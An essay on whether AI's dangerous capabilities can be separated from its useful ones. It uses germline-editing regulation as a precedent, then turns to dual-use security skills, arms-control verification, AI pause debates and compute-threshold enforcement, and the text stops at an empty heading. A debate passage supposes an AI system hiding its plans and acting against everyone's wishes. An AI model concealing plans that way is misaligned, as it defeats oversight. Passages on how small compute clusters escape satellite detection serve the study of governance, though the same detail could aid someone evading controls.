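# Can the dangerous part of AI be separated from the rest?

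## Germline editing and what makes a dangerous use separable

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to slow the development of AI or halt the riskiest part of it. They often argue that societies have declined to pursue other technologies within their reach and could do so again. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates*, lists human cloning, advanced bioweapons and human germline engineering among the technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing. Germline engineering, or heritable genome editing, means changing genes in an egg, a sperm cell or an embryo so that the child and the child's descendants can inherit the change. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, includes it in a similar list. She finds it notable that countries have held back without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks the technology would make them more competitive.

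Opponents of a slowdown answer that such precedents are easy cases. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that people can readily restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well for about the same price. A country without nuclear power can burn gas or coal. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many states built them despite the effort to limit their spread. They concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but discount it because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. Their reasoning extends to germline editing, because medicine could drop the dangerous part of gene editing and lose little, as treatments that leave the germline alone deliver most of the benefit. On this view, AI has no such part to drop. The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* likens pausing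 AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have stalled progress on most other technologies.

The opponents can accept that gene editing has a *separable* danger and deny that AI does. A danger is separable if people can recognise the dangerous part of a technology and forgo it while keeping most of the benefit of the rest. People in this debate usually mention germline editing as one item in a list, but how the line around it works in practice matters a good deal for the comparison.

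### Somatic and heritable editing

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as an instruction, most often for making a protein, and a genome is all of an organism's DNA. Gene editing changes the DNA at a chosen place. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* traces the best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, to a 2012 article by Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues, and notes that the two scientists received the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. A short guide molecule leads a cutting protein, Cas9, to a matching DNA sequence, where it cuts both strands. When the cell repairs the break, the repair can disable the gene, or it can write in a new sequence if the scientist supplies a template. Newer methods, base editing and prime editing, rewrite small stretches of DNA without cutting through both strands.

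Researchers worry most about two kinds of error. An off-target edit changes the DNA outside the intended place. Mosaicism occurs when the edit reaches only some of an embryo's cells, so the child would have a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Newer tools such as base editing may help. A *Nature* study of September 2026 compared base editing with CRISPR-Cas9 in early human embryos. According to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Čeští vědci prozkoumali možnosti genetické úpravy lidských embryí*, the embryos coped well with damage to one strand of DNA but repaired double-strand breaks much less reliably.

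The same gene-editing tools can be used on somatic cells or to make heritable changes. Somatic cells are the body's non-reproductive cells, such as those of the blood or the liver. Editing them can treat a patient without affecting the patient's descendants. Heritable editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos. A change in an early embryo can reach every tissue of the future person, including the cells that will become that person's own eggs or sperm. A successful edit would spare descendants a disease, but they would also inherit any mistake, without having had a say in it.

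Somatic editing is already a branch of medicine. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*, from July 2026, describes treatments in clinical use that save lives and ease severe genetic disease. It also reports that patients can still pass the mutation on to their children.

### The 2018 births and the calls for a moratorium

Scientists had drawn a line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of human genome editing before anyone is known to have crossed it. The First International Summit on Human Genome Editing, in December 2015, drew more than 3,000 scientists from over 50 countries. Its organising committee considered somatic treatments for diseases such as sickle-cell disease permissible after careful evaluation under existing rules. It wanted heritable editing prohibited until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was a consensus in favour, according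 to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

In November 2018, at the second summit, in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, from embryos he had edited with CRISPR to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He had disabled the CCR5 gene, which is believed to help the virus enter cells, and had placed edited embryos in two women. The edit cured no disease. *Parental Selective Reproduction* (Lavazza, 2019) quotes a description of the procedure as "misguided, premature, unnecessary and largely useless". The Chinese government changed the law, and He Jiankui served three years in prison. He has since said that the children are healthy, but nobody has verified this, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome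 Editing*, Foong's summary of a 2025 talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely.

The births set off an argument about whether the existing disapproval was enough. On 13 March 2019 a group that included Charpentier and the geneticist Eric Lander published a call in *Nature* for a global moratorium. It would cover implanting edited embryos and creating children from edited eggs or sperm, but not laboratory research or somatic treatment (Getz and Dellaire, 2019, *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*). Each country would make a voluntary pledge, rather than sign a treaty, to allow no heritable use until certain conditions were met, including a compelling clinical case and a broad societal consensus (European Scientist, *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing*).

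Doudna did not sign. She objected to an indefinite moratorium and feared that it would suppress open discussion. Getz and Dellaire thought her complaint about length was something of a straw man, since the proposed moratorium was temporary. Medical Xpress (2019) published a different objection, that a fixed five-year period is a crude and arbitrary way to regulate a technology that might become fit for use sooner.

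There was still no such use on 27 May 2025, when three gene and cell therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. They were the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies and research institutions, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that nobody can yet make heritable editing safe, that the world lacks the regulation and ethical agreement to handle it, and that there is "no compelling medical need" for it. To enforce the moratorium, the organizations proposed that governments strengthen legal prohibitions, that institutions deny funding and academic credit to scientists who do unsanctioned work, and that suppliers and regulators restrict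 access to the necessary equipment, materials and approval routes.

The organisations that asked for this make, study and sell somatic therapies, and they warned that a premature attempt at heritable editing could damage the credibility of their whole field. People with a stake in the permitted use therefore have their own reason to police the forbidden one.

By November 2025 companies had begun to push for heritable genome editing, and the three bodies restated their position. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* rejects the claim that the technology is ready. It calls for safety data from several generations of non-human primates before anyone proceeds, and does not promise approval even with those data.

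Companies are still working on embryo editing. In March 2026 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie launched Origin Genomics in New York, her second embryo-editing startup, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*. Origin tests its editors on stem cells that its scientists extract from donated embryos, and a San Francisco company, Preventive, does similar work. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Tie hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the rule that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, from considering any trial with edited embryos.

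In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported base editing of human embryos in a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, called the work exciting and asked for a temporary moratorium. In August Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, again argued for waiting at least ten years; Hunt heads the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. Tie then cited the Columbia work in *Trends in Genetics* and asked for public funding and new regulatory routes towards clinical use. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* reports that a European survey published in July found more supporters than opponents of embryo editing. The prohibitions stand, and NPR reports that most scientists still think it premature to start a pregnancy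 with an edited embryo. But editing tools are better than they were in 2018, and companies now openly want to end the restraint, which was not the case then.

### Where the line lies

Countries got this result without giving up gene editing. The editor that treats a patient's blood cells can also edit an embryo, and in many places scientists may use it on embryos in a dish. The law and the profession forbid the act of starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, egg or sperm cell.

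In the clearest example, Britain's fertility regulator has licensed a project that edits human embryos. The researchers must work within the first 14 days of development, then destroy the embryos, and they may not transfer any into a woman. NPR calls gene-edited babies illegal in the United States, and in effect they are. According to Foong's summary of a talk by Greely, no explicit federal law bans germline editing research, but the government restricts its funding and the FDA may not consider an application to edit embryos for heritable change.

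*Genome Editing in Medicine* describes a stricter proposal from 2015, a moratorium on editing human embryos even in the laboratory, which did not stop research groups from publishing a series of embryo studies. In 2017 the American Society of Human Genetics opposed any editing "that culminates in human pregnancy" but saw no reason to prohibit laboratory work on embryos, given oversight and the donors' consent. Banning embryo research would have deprived many laboratories of useful knowledge, while banning pregnancies from edited embryos deprives very few people of anything they could safely have now.

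Prohibiting germline editing gives up little medical benefit because two alternatives remain. Somatic editing treats people who are already ill, and embryo screening lets most couples avoid passing on a disease. A couple at risk can create embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), have a laboratory test each one for the mutation, and transfer only an embryo without it. This works for most couples because some of their embryos will usually escape the disease. If one parent has one copy of a dominant mutation, which causes disease with a single copy, about half the embryos inherit it. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive mutation, which causes disease only with two copies, about three quarters of the embryos escape the disease. Screening fails outright only in rare cases, such as when both partners have two copies of a recessive mutation and every embryo would inherit the disease.

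Screening can still fail in practice because IVF yields few embryos. TecnoAndroid describes Ian Watts, who carries the variant behind Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, a degenerative nerve disorder. After three IVF cycles, he and his partner had eight embryos with normal chromosomes, but only three lacked the variant. The couple hoped for three or four children, and not every embryo leads to a birth. Nicole Ezra, whom NPR interviewed, has an inherited condition that leads to colorectal cancer. Several rounds of IVF gave her and her husband one healthy embryo, and she miscarried. The couple have since invested in Origin and donated three of their affected embryos to it.

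The line is also blurred in places, such as embryo research and mitochondrial replacement. In embryo research, laboratories may lawfully do nearly everything that a heritable treatment would need. Origin does this with the stated aim of reaching the clinic, and each success makes the forbidden act look more reasonable. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own that a child inherits from the mother. Doctors can replace a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's, and the child then carries donor DNA that a daughter can pass on. That is plainly a heritable change, yet Lavazza calls the 2018 births the first deliberate modification of the human germline. He sets mitochondrial replacement apart because it prevents one specific type of disease and does not allow the broad interventions that CRISPR does. Rule-makers can defend this exception only if they consider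 purpose as well as heredity.

Somatic editing is permitted, but it isn't necessarily safe. ČT24 reports that a six-year-old girl in China died seven days after a gene-editing treatment aimed at her brain, and that a child in a Shanghai trial of a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy also died. Societies accept somatic editing under medical supervision despite such deaths. Its harms fall on a patient who was already ill, and doctors can stop a trial, whereas heritable edits pass to later generations.

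### Three tests

Much of the appeal of the germline precedent comes from features that another technology may or may not have. Three questions bring them out:

- Can people recognise the dangerous part in time?
- Does most of the value stay on the permitted side?
- How hard is the step from the permitted side to the forbidden one?

Germline editing is easy to recognize. An inspector can establish whether an edited embryo is in a woman's uterus without a theory of which edits are dangerous. The act also requires an IVF laboratory, which limits where it can happen. Catching a violator beforehand is harder. The world learned of the 2018 births because He Jiankui announced them, and Greely, in the same talk, acknowledged that work close to human use might be going on in secret. But the harm spreads slowly. One violation produces one child or a few, and an error would take a human generation to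 reach anyone else, so regulators who learn of the act late can still respond while the damage is small, as happened in 2018. A danger that could spread in days would have to be caught much sooner.

A ban on germline editing leaves much of the value in place, though people count that value differently. Tie speaks of hundreds of millions of people with inherited diseases, but Greely says embryo editing would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction". Both can be right, because Tie is counting everyone with such a disease, and editing an embryo cures nobody who is already alive. A ban deprives prospective parents for whom screening fails, so Greely's count is the better measure of the loss. The loss would be larger if one also counted enhancement, meaning the selection or improvement of traits such as height or intelligence in healthy children. Tie says Origin has no interest in enhancement.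 Katie Hasson, who runs the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group, does not believe that the investors in these firms share that restraint, and companies already sell embryo screening for height and IQ. Someone who values enhancement highly will think the ban gives up a lot. On the medical benefits alone, which most parties to the debate accept, germline editing can be banned without losing much of the value.

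Little technical difficulty separates embryo research from the dangerous use of germline editing. A laboratory that can edit an embryo for research needs only to transfer it to a patient, and fertility clinics transfer embryos every day. He Jiankui did it in 2018 with much cruder tools than today's. The step is still long for a scientist who insists on knowing that the child will be healthy, because nobody has the multigenerational safety data that ISCT wants, but it is short for one willing to gamble. Base editing shortens it for both. The barriers are mostly social: criminal law, regulators' refusal to look at applications, and the contempt of colleagues. The guardrails that the three bodies proposed in 2025, such as restricting access to equipment, are an attempt to make the step technically harder, but they would not reach everywhere. R. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics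 at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are looser.

So a ban can last for some years even when the banned use is only a short technical step away, provided that few people badly want to take that step. How much comfort this gives advocates of slowing AI depends on why so few do. Greely's explanation was the absence of a good use case, political resistance and a lack of money to be made. Barnett and colleagues would add the long wait for any competitive gain. None of these is quite the same as separability, since a dangerous use could be easy to mark off and still tempt many people. Eight years with three known children is also a brief record, and for most of that time there was no well-funded effort to change the rules.

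### The AI terms

A few terms help in asking the same three questions about AI. An AI *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers *train* a model rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule. A program runs the model on a vast number of examples and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called *weights*, so that its outputs improve. A large model has billions of weights. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned and are stored as a computer file, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

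A narrow model does one kind of task, such as playing Go. A *general-purpose model* learns from broad data and does many kinds of task, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. Aguirre's examples are GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. Much of the training of such a model is predicting the next word in a text, and skill at this has carried over into reasoning, programming and the sciences, which somewhat surprised the field. Developers have found that using more computation in training reliably improves results on the training task and usually brings new abilities.

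An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps with some autonomy, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A developer builds one by writing software around a model. This software, which Aguirre calls "scaffolding", calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it chooses and feeds the results back to it. Scaffolding needs no new training run, so a developer can use it to turn a model that answers questions in a chat window into an agent.

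## The view that AI has no separable dangerous part

People who say that AI has no separable dangerous part can mean different things. Some mean that the same skill does both harm and good. Others mean that AI will reach so much of the economy that any serious restriction would cost too much, or that no inspector could tell forbidden AI from permitted AI. People often make these claims together, but they rest on different facts, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

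### One skill, two uses

Software security offers the clearest example of a single skill with two uses. Some mistakes in large programs, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider do things the programmer never intended. Security researchers and criminals both look for vulnerabilities, the researchers to fix them and the criminals to break in.

Suppose a company's server receives messages over the internet, each beginning with its length in bytes. The program reserves 256 bytes of memory for the message, then copies in as many bytes as the sender stated. The programmer forgot to check that the stated length is no more than 256. If a sender states 1,000 and sends that many bytes, the program writes 744 bytes past the end of the reserved space, over whatever is stored there.

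A defender and an attacker would find this mistake in the same way. They would read the code, or send the server strange messages and watch for crashes. They would have to notice that the program trusts a number supplied by a stranger, then work out what the extra bytes would overwrite. They would probably confirm the suspicion by building a test message that crashes the server. The work so far looks the same whichever of them is doing it, and a model that does it well for one will do it well for the other.

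After the crash, the defender adds a line that rejects any message longer than 256 bytes, checks that ordinary messages still get through, and sends the corrected program to everyone who runs it. The attacker instead has to build a working attack, known as an exploit. A crash only stops the server. To take it over, the attacker must choose the extra bytes so that the program starts following the attacker's instructions. Modern operating systems make this difficult by shuffling where programs keep things in memory and blocking instructions from running in areas meant for data. The attacker needs a way around each protection, which may require a second vulnerability, and the exploit has to work on machines the attacker has never seen.

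Attack and defence are nearly the same ability when it comes to finding software flaws, but less so when it comes to exploiting them. In principle, a developer could offer a model that finds and repairs flaws but will not build exploits. It is doubtful that this would achieve much. Writing an exploit is still programming, and it draws on the same understanding of memory as finding the flaw. Defenders also write exploits, for instance to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix before others on a long list. Even a repair helps attackers, who can compare the old program with the corrected one, see the added check, and target anyone who has not yet updated. Only measurement can show how closely the abilities to find and exploit flaws rise together in actual models.

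Developers also have limited control over which abilities a general-purpose model acquires. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of the company's GPT-4 model, which could navigate a map and draw pictures by writing code, although nobody had trained it for either task. On this view, a dangerous ability is often just a useful one that someone has applied to a different problem.

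Software is a favourable case for the argument, though, because an attacker with a finished exploit needs little besides a computer and a connection. In other fields, causing harm takes more than knowledge. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes AI as adding missing rungs to a ladder a person is already climbing. Other rungs include money, materials and access, and the ones still missing matter as much as the AI's abilities. A model may explain how to enrich uranium, but the person still needs centrifuges. An argument that works for hacking may therefore overstate the same model's danger in fields where the missing rungs are physical.

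Germline law deals with a skill that has both acceptable and dangerous uses by forbidding one act, the transfer of an edited embryo. The equivalent act in software is running an exploit against someone else's machine without permission, which is already a crime in many countries. But offenders are hard to catch, because an exploit can come from anywhere and reach thousands of machines within hours.

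### The cost of restricting something general

Even if a dangerous use of AI did involve some separate skill, restricting AI might still sacrifice too much, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Economists use this term for technologies such as the steam engine and the computer, which spread through most of the economy and become cheaper and better as they spread. Hickey places general-purpose AI models in this class and cites an estimate that applications built on them could help with around half of the tasks in the economy. He expects military benefits to follow the economic ones, as they did when electrification made naval ships faster and harder to detect. A ban on a technology that helps with half of all tasks would deprive nearly everyone, whereas a ban on heritable editing deprives a small number of prospective parents.

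The same point appears in writing on arms control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) describe sceptics who think AI is exceptionally hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology developed by civilians. Among other texts, they cite for this view a 2019 news report in which Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, warned that AI arms control might not be possible.

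Scharre and Lamberth concede much of the sceptics' case. They write that armies could understand a rule of "no gas" but not one of "no AI", because people disagree about what counts as AI. They compare it to a hypothetical pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Such a pledge would have left unclear whether armies could move troops by civilian railway or merchant steamship, and no state would have kept it. Many military uses of AI are equally mundane, such as predicting when a vehicle will need repair.

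Scharre and Lamberth also describe how governments of that period instead tried to regulate particular products of industry, including submarines, aircraft, poison gas and exploding bullets, and sometimes succeeded. They attribute the failures to the way the weapons worked in war, not to any difficulty in defining a submarine or a need to restrict engines in civilian life. Submarines and bombers were hard to use within the agreed limits, and states abandoned the limits once they were fighting. If they are right, we can infer from a technology's breadth that a ban on all of it would fail, but much less about whether a ban on one application would.

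A pause on training new models would also be hard to extend to chips, because consumer electronics and scientific computing depend on the same hardware. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that most pause proposals leave out chip development. If the computation that a given sum of money buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it grows sixteenfold in a decade. Developers could then train much more powerful models as soon as the pause ended, and the essay argues that this sudden jump would probably be more dangerous than steady progress. Lifting the pause gradually would soften the jump, but the essay considers this politically unlikely.

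The argument from breadth is also easy to overstate because it tends to count the value of the whole technology, while few people who want to slow AI propose withdrawing the models already in use. A halt would lose the value that later models would have added beyond what people could still get from existing ones. That loss may still be enormous, but the share of the economy that AI touches is not a measure of it.

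### What an inspector could see

A rule between rival countries usually lasts only if each can tell whether the others are keeping it. Checking is harder when a technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and nearly every technology is dual use to some degree. Hickey builds on a 2023 proposal by the international relations scholars Vaynman and Volpe that this degree matters and has two dimensions.

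They call one dimension distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on physical features, how much the military and civilian versions share in development, how states deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. A battleship's large guns and heavy armour distinguish it from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. If a state can disguise military use as civilian, its rivals need more monitoring to catch it, through better intelligence or on-site inspections.

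The other dimension is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors would learn beyond what they came to check. An inspector looking for armed drones in a civilian drone factory would also see how the factory makes its power systems, which a competitor could copy, and how much military production the country could manage in a war. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about anything except nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control, because the first makes inspections more necessary and the second makes them riskier to accept.

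| | Narrow use | Use throughout the economy or the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970; early satellites | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology; long-range rockets before 1970; biotechnology before 1953 | Biotechnology since 1953; drones; cyber weapons; satellites since 1970; AI, by their forecast |

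They tested the idea on twenty-four weapons technologies, some of them split into periods, for a total of twenty-nine cases. Missiles are the most instructive, because they moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles then used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, militaries had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known open sites, so American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on missile limits in the SALT negotiations.

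Satellites, by contrast, became harder to separate into dangerous and harmless kinds. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, because officials thought they could recognise such a weapon. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to approach and dock with other satellites, which meant that a craft able to repair a satellite could also wreck one. Armies and businesses were also coming to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A technology's place on the two dimensions can therefore change within a decade or two, and AI's place today may not last.

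Peaceful and military biotechnology have always been hard to tell apart, since the organisms are microscopic and many have peaceful uses. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dealt with this by banning only the use of biological and chemical weapons in war, which other states can see. Biotechnology was a narrow field at first, but after discoveries in molecular biology in the 1950s it spread through medicine and industry. This moved it into the dead zone, where a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used. States still agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe find in that zone. They count it in favour of their theory because nobody can properly verify compliance.

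Scharre and Lamberth judge the same history differently. They list the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, despite some violations, and note that several bans have worked without formal verification. Both assessments can be true, since one is about whether states could check compliance and the other is about whether they mostly complied. Compliance is what matters to someone hoping for restraint. Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether states want a ban depends most on how useful the weapon is, and that ancient taboos against poison also helped. There is no such taboo against AI, and governments expect it to be very useful.

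Vaynman and Volpe forecast that AI will fall in the dead zone. They expect the evidence of a military AI system's purpose to lie deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. States will refuse this access, they argue, because the same methods are used throughout their other forces and their industries. Scharre and Lamberth add that a missile guided by AI may look the same as one without it, and that a country could change the software after inspectors leave far more easily than it could build a new missile.

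The forecast has a weaker basis than the rest of their work, however. AI was not among the twenty-four technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only support weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, explaining that states had little to gain from limiting them. AI, like electricity, supports weapons rather than being one, yet many people now think states would gain a lot from limiting it. Vaynman and Volpe's question is also narrower than the one about slowing AI. They ask whether an outsider can tell a military system from a civilian one, but a commercial model with no military purpose might be dangerous too.

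### Four places to look for a difference

Hickey accepts that general-purpose models are highly integrated and that their civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish, but he thinks the difficulty varies over a model's life. He looks for differences between the two uses at four levels.

- *Inputs* are the data, algorithms and computing power that go into a model. All three serve any purpose. The computers that model the climate can also run simulations for military planning. Hickey thinks that computing power still offers the most promising place to look at this level.
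- *Capabilities* are what the model can do after training. He finds the ambiguity especially marked here, and he expects it to grow as models become more general. A model that helps with medical diagnosis could help with triage on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence.
- *Use cases* are the systems that people build around a model. Software for planning a company's deliveries can plan an army's supplies.
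- *Deployment* is how institutions put a system to work. A state that wants to turn a civilian system to military use has to test it for that use, connect it to military hardware and make it compatible with existing defence systems. The more this costs and the longer it takes, the easier the conversion is to notice.

Hickey's examples are short and mostly hypothetical, and he treats the four levels as overlapping because developers keep training models after release. But his scheme helps clarify the disagreement. People who say that the dangerous part of AI can't be separated are usually thinking of capabilities, and Hickey would largely agree with them at that level. Gene editing couldn't be separated by capability either, and the line between its safe and dangerous uses is drawn at deployment.

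### Does it follow that restraint is futile?

Even if the sceptics are right that nobody can remove the dangerous part of AI while keeping the rest, it does not follow that restraint is futile. The fact that the two cannot be separated would also be a reason to have neither. To conclude that restraint is futile, one must also assume that societies could not, or should not, restrict the useful part.

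*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a worldwide pause is unlikely because every country stands to gain by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating. It rejects the comparison with the ban on chemical weapons, arguing that AI able to match people generally would be the most useful invention ever made. Even if governments did manage a global pause, the essay argues, the power needed to enforce it would increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. It adds that a pause would also hold back safety work, because research on safety and research on ability are almost inseparable. Its example is training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which made models both better behaved and more useful.

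One reply to the essay objects that it assumes arms control is impossible without arguing for this. That is a little unfair, because the essay does give reasons, but they depend on governments expecting to benefit from racing ahead. A government that believed advanced AI would endanger its own population would have much less to gain from cheating. According to the essay, it is unlikely that every government can be persuaded that AI is as hard to make safe as pessimists believe. That may be right, but it is a prediction about persuasion and has little to do with separability. If the dangerous part of AI can't be separated from the rest, a pause means giving up more, and the critics then need to show that this is too much to give up or that nobody will agree to it.

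Others reply to the sceptics that societies could regulate applications of AI while encouraging work on the tool itself, as they do with gene editing, which is also a general tool. Scharre and Lamberth's history gives this some support, since states limited poison gas without limiting chemistry. The comparison is a good reply to the argument from breadth, but it is less convincing where an application is hard to see. Regulating by application requires some way to enforce the rules, so a person who likes the comparison could still want to delay the most powerful models until the tools for enforcement exist. The comparison also leaves out the fact that a gene-editing tool does nothing until a scientist uses it. If a model could cause harm on its own initiative, for example while its developer was still testing it, a rule about applications would apply too late to prevent it.

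Some people draw the opposite conclusion from inseparability and ask for a wider halt. David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023), a contribution to the same forum debate, discusses what a moratorium should include and when it should work. Another contributor wanted a pause only once tests showed that a model had dangerous abilities. Manheim replied in a comment that any general AI system powerful enough for serious misuse would also risk a takeoff, a rapid and uncontrolled rise in AI's abilities. He wrote that the risk of misuse and general ability are "exactly the same thing". He wanted a ban on very large models until regulators had a working system for judging them, partly because he thought nobody knows how new abilities arise and partly because international agreements take years to negotiate.

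The other writer disputed the premise, arguing that misuse should become possible earlier and that tests could catch it at that stage. A person who misuses an AI system helps it, so the system has no need to hide what it is doing. It might design a dangerous pathogen and leave the person to have it made and released. A system acting against everyone's wishes would have to hide its plans and do the physical part without willing help. This seems a strong objection to the word "exactly", because it shows that the two dangers could arise at different times. But it includes no estimate of the gap, and Manheim's case for acting early still holds if the gap is short.

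The history of arms control also gives Manheim's conclusion some support, because a broad ban can be easier to check than a narrow one. Scharre and Lamberth note that Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missile because inspectors could count missiles more easily than they could tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. They suggest that states worried about swarms of small AI-guided drones might ban all small armed drones, whatever software the drones run. They also find that complete bans have generally lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Banning some harmless things can make a rule enforceable, and the case for doing so is stronger when the dangerous part is harder to distinguish from the rest.

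Even a broad ban has to specify which systems it covers. Manheim defended a ban on very large models by saying that nobody could write a clear criterion for when a system becomes too dangerous. The other writer replied that such a ban already contains a criterion, "more powerful than GPT-4".

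## The view that the line can be drawn at the scale of training

A ban on models "more powerful than GPT-4" needs a measure of power that people can apply before a model exists. Most people who want such a line base it on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a developer trains a model. People usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

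The case for drawing the line at the scale of training starts from *scaling laws*, the regular improvement in models as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) increases. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that more capable models carry larger risks because people can misuse them in more ways and more people come to rely on them. Compute can therefore stand in for ability, and ability for risk, though Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk.

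Supporters of a compute threshold still prefer it, mainly because a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, from the number of chips and the length of the run, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until it exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would rather limit training by the abilities of the finished system, but that nobody can confidently predict those in advance. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. Compute is also easy to audit, because a cloud company that rents out chips can confirm how much a customer used without learning the customer's methods. And because large runs are expensive, a threshold doesn't affect most universities and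 small firms.

### The arithmetic of a training run

One widely used AI chip, Nvidia's H100, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, or close to 10¹⁵ (a one followed by fifteen zeros). Suppose a developer has 10,000 such chips and runs them for 90 days. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 35% of their top speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the total is

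10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The same cluster would pass the various lines that people have drawn at very different times.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on this cluster | A rule that uses the number |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 48 minutes | Monitoring starts in MIRI's proposed treaty |
| 10²³ | 8 hours | MIRI's proposed limit on further training of existing models |
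| 10²⁴ | 3.3 days | MIRI's proposed ban on new training runs |
| 10²⁵ | 33 days | Duties under the EU's AI Act |
| 10²⁶ | 331 days | Duties in California |
| 10²⁷ | 9 years | A ban that Aguirre has proposed |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, so 10,000 would have cost about $310 million before the building and the network. They would also draw about 10 megawatts continuously. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden cluster could get before inspectors could no longer find it. A cluster of 10,000 chips can be detected from its cooling alone, because it needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres. In a small sample, one researcher's program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. At 1,000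 chips the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, and they can't rule out that a government set on concealment could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Satellites could help to police a high line but would be of little use for a low one. With 1,000 chips working at the efficiency assumed above, a developer would need nine years to reach 10²⁶ operations but only 33 days to reach 10²⁴. A hundred chips would reach 10²⁴ in eleven months.

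Enforcing a low training threshold requires tracking the chips themselves. For new chips this looks possible, because the industry has very few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make the high-speed memory. Existing chips are harder to track. Outside researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further research would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

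### The uranium comparison

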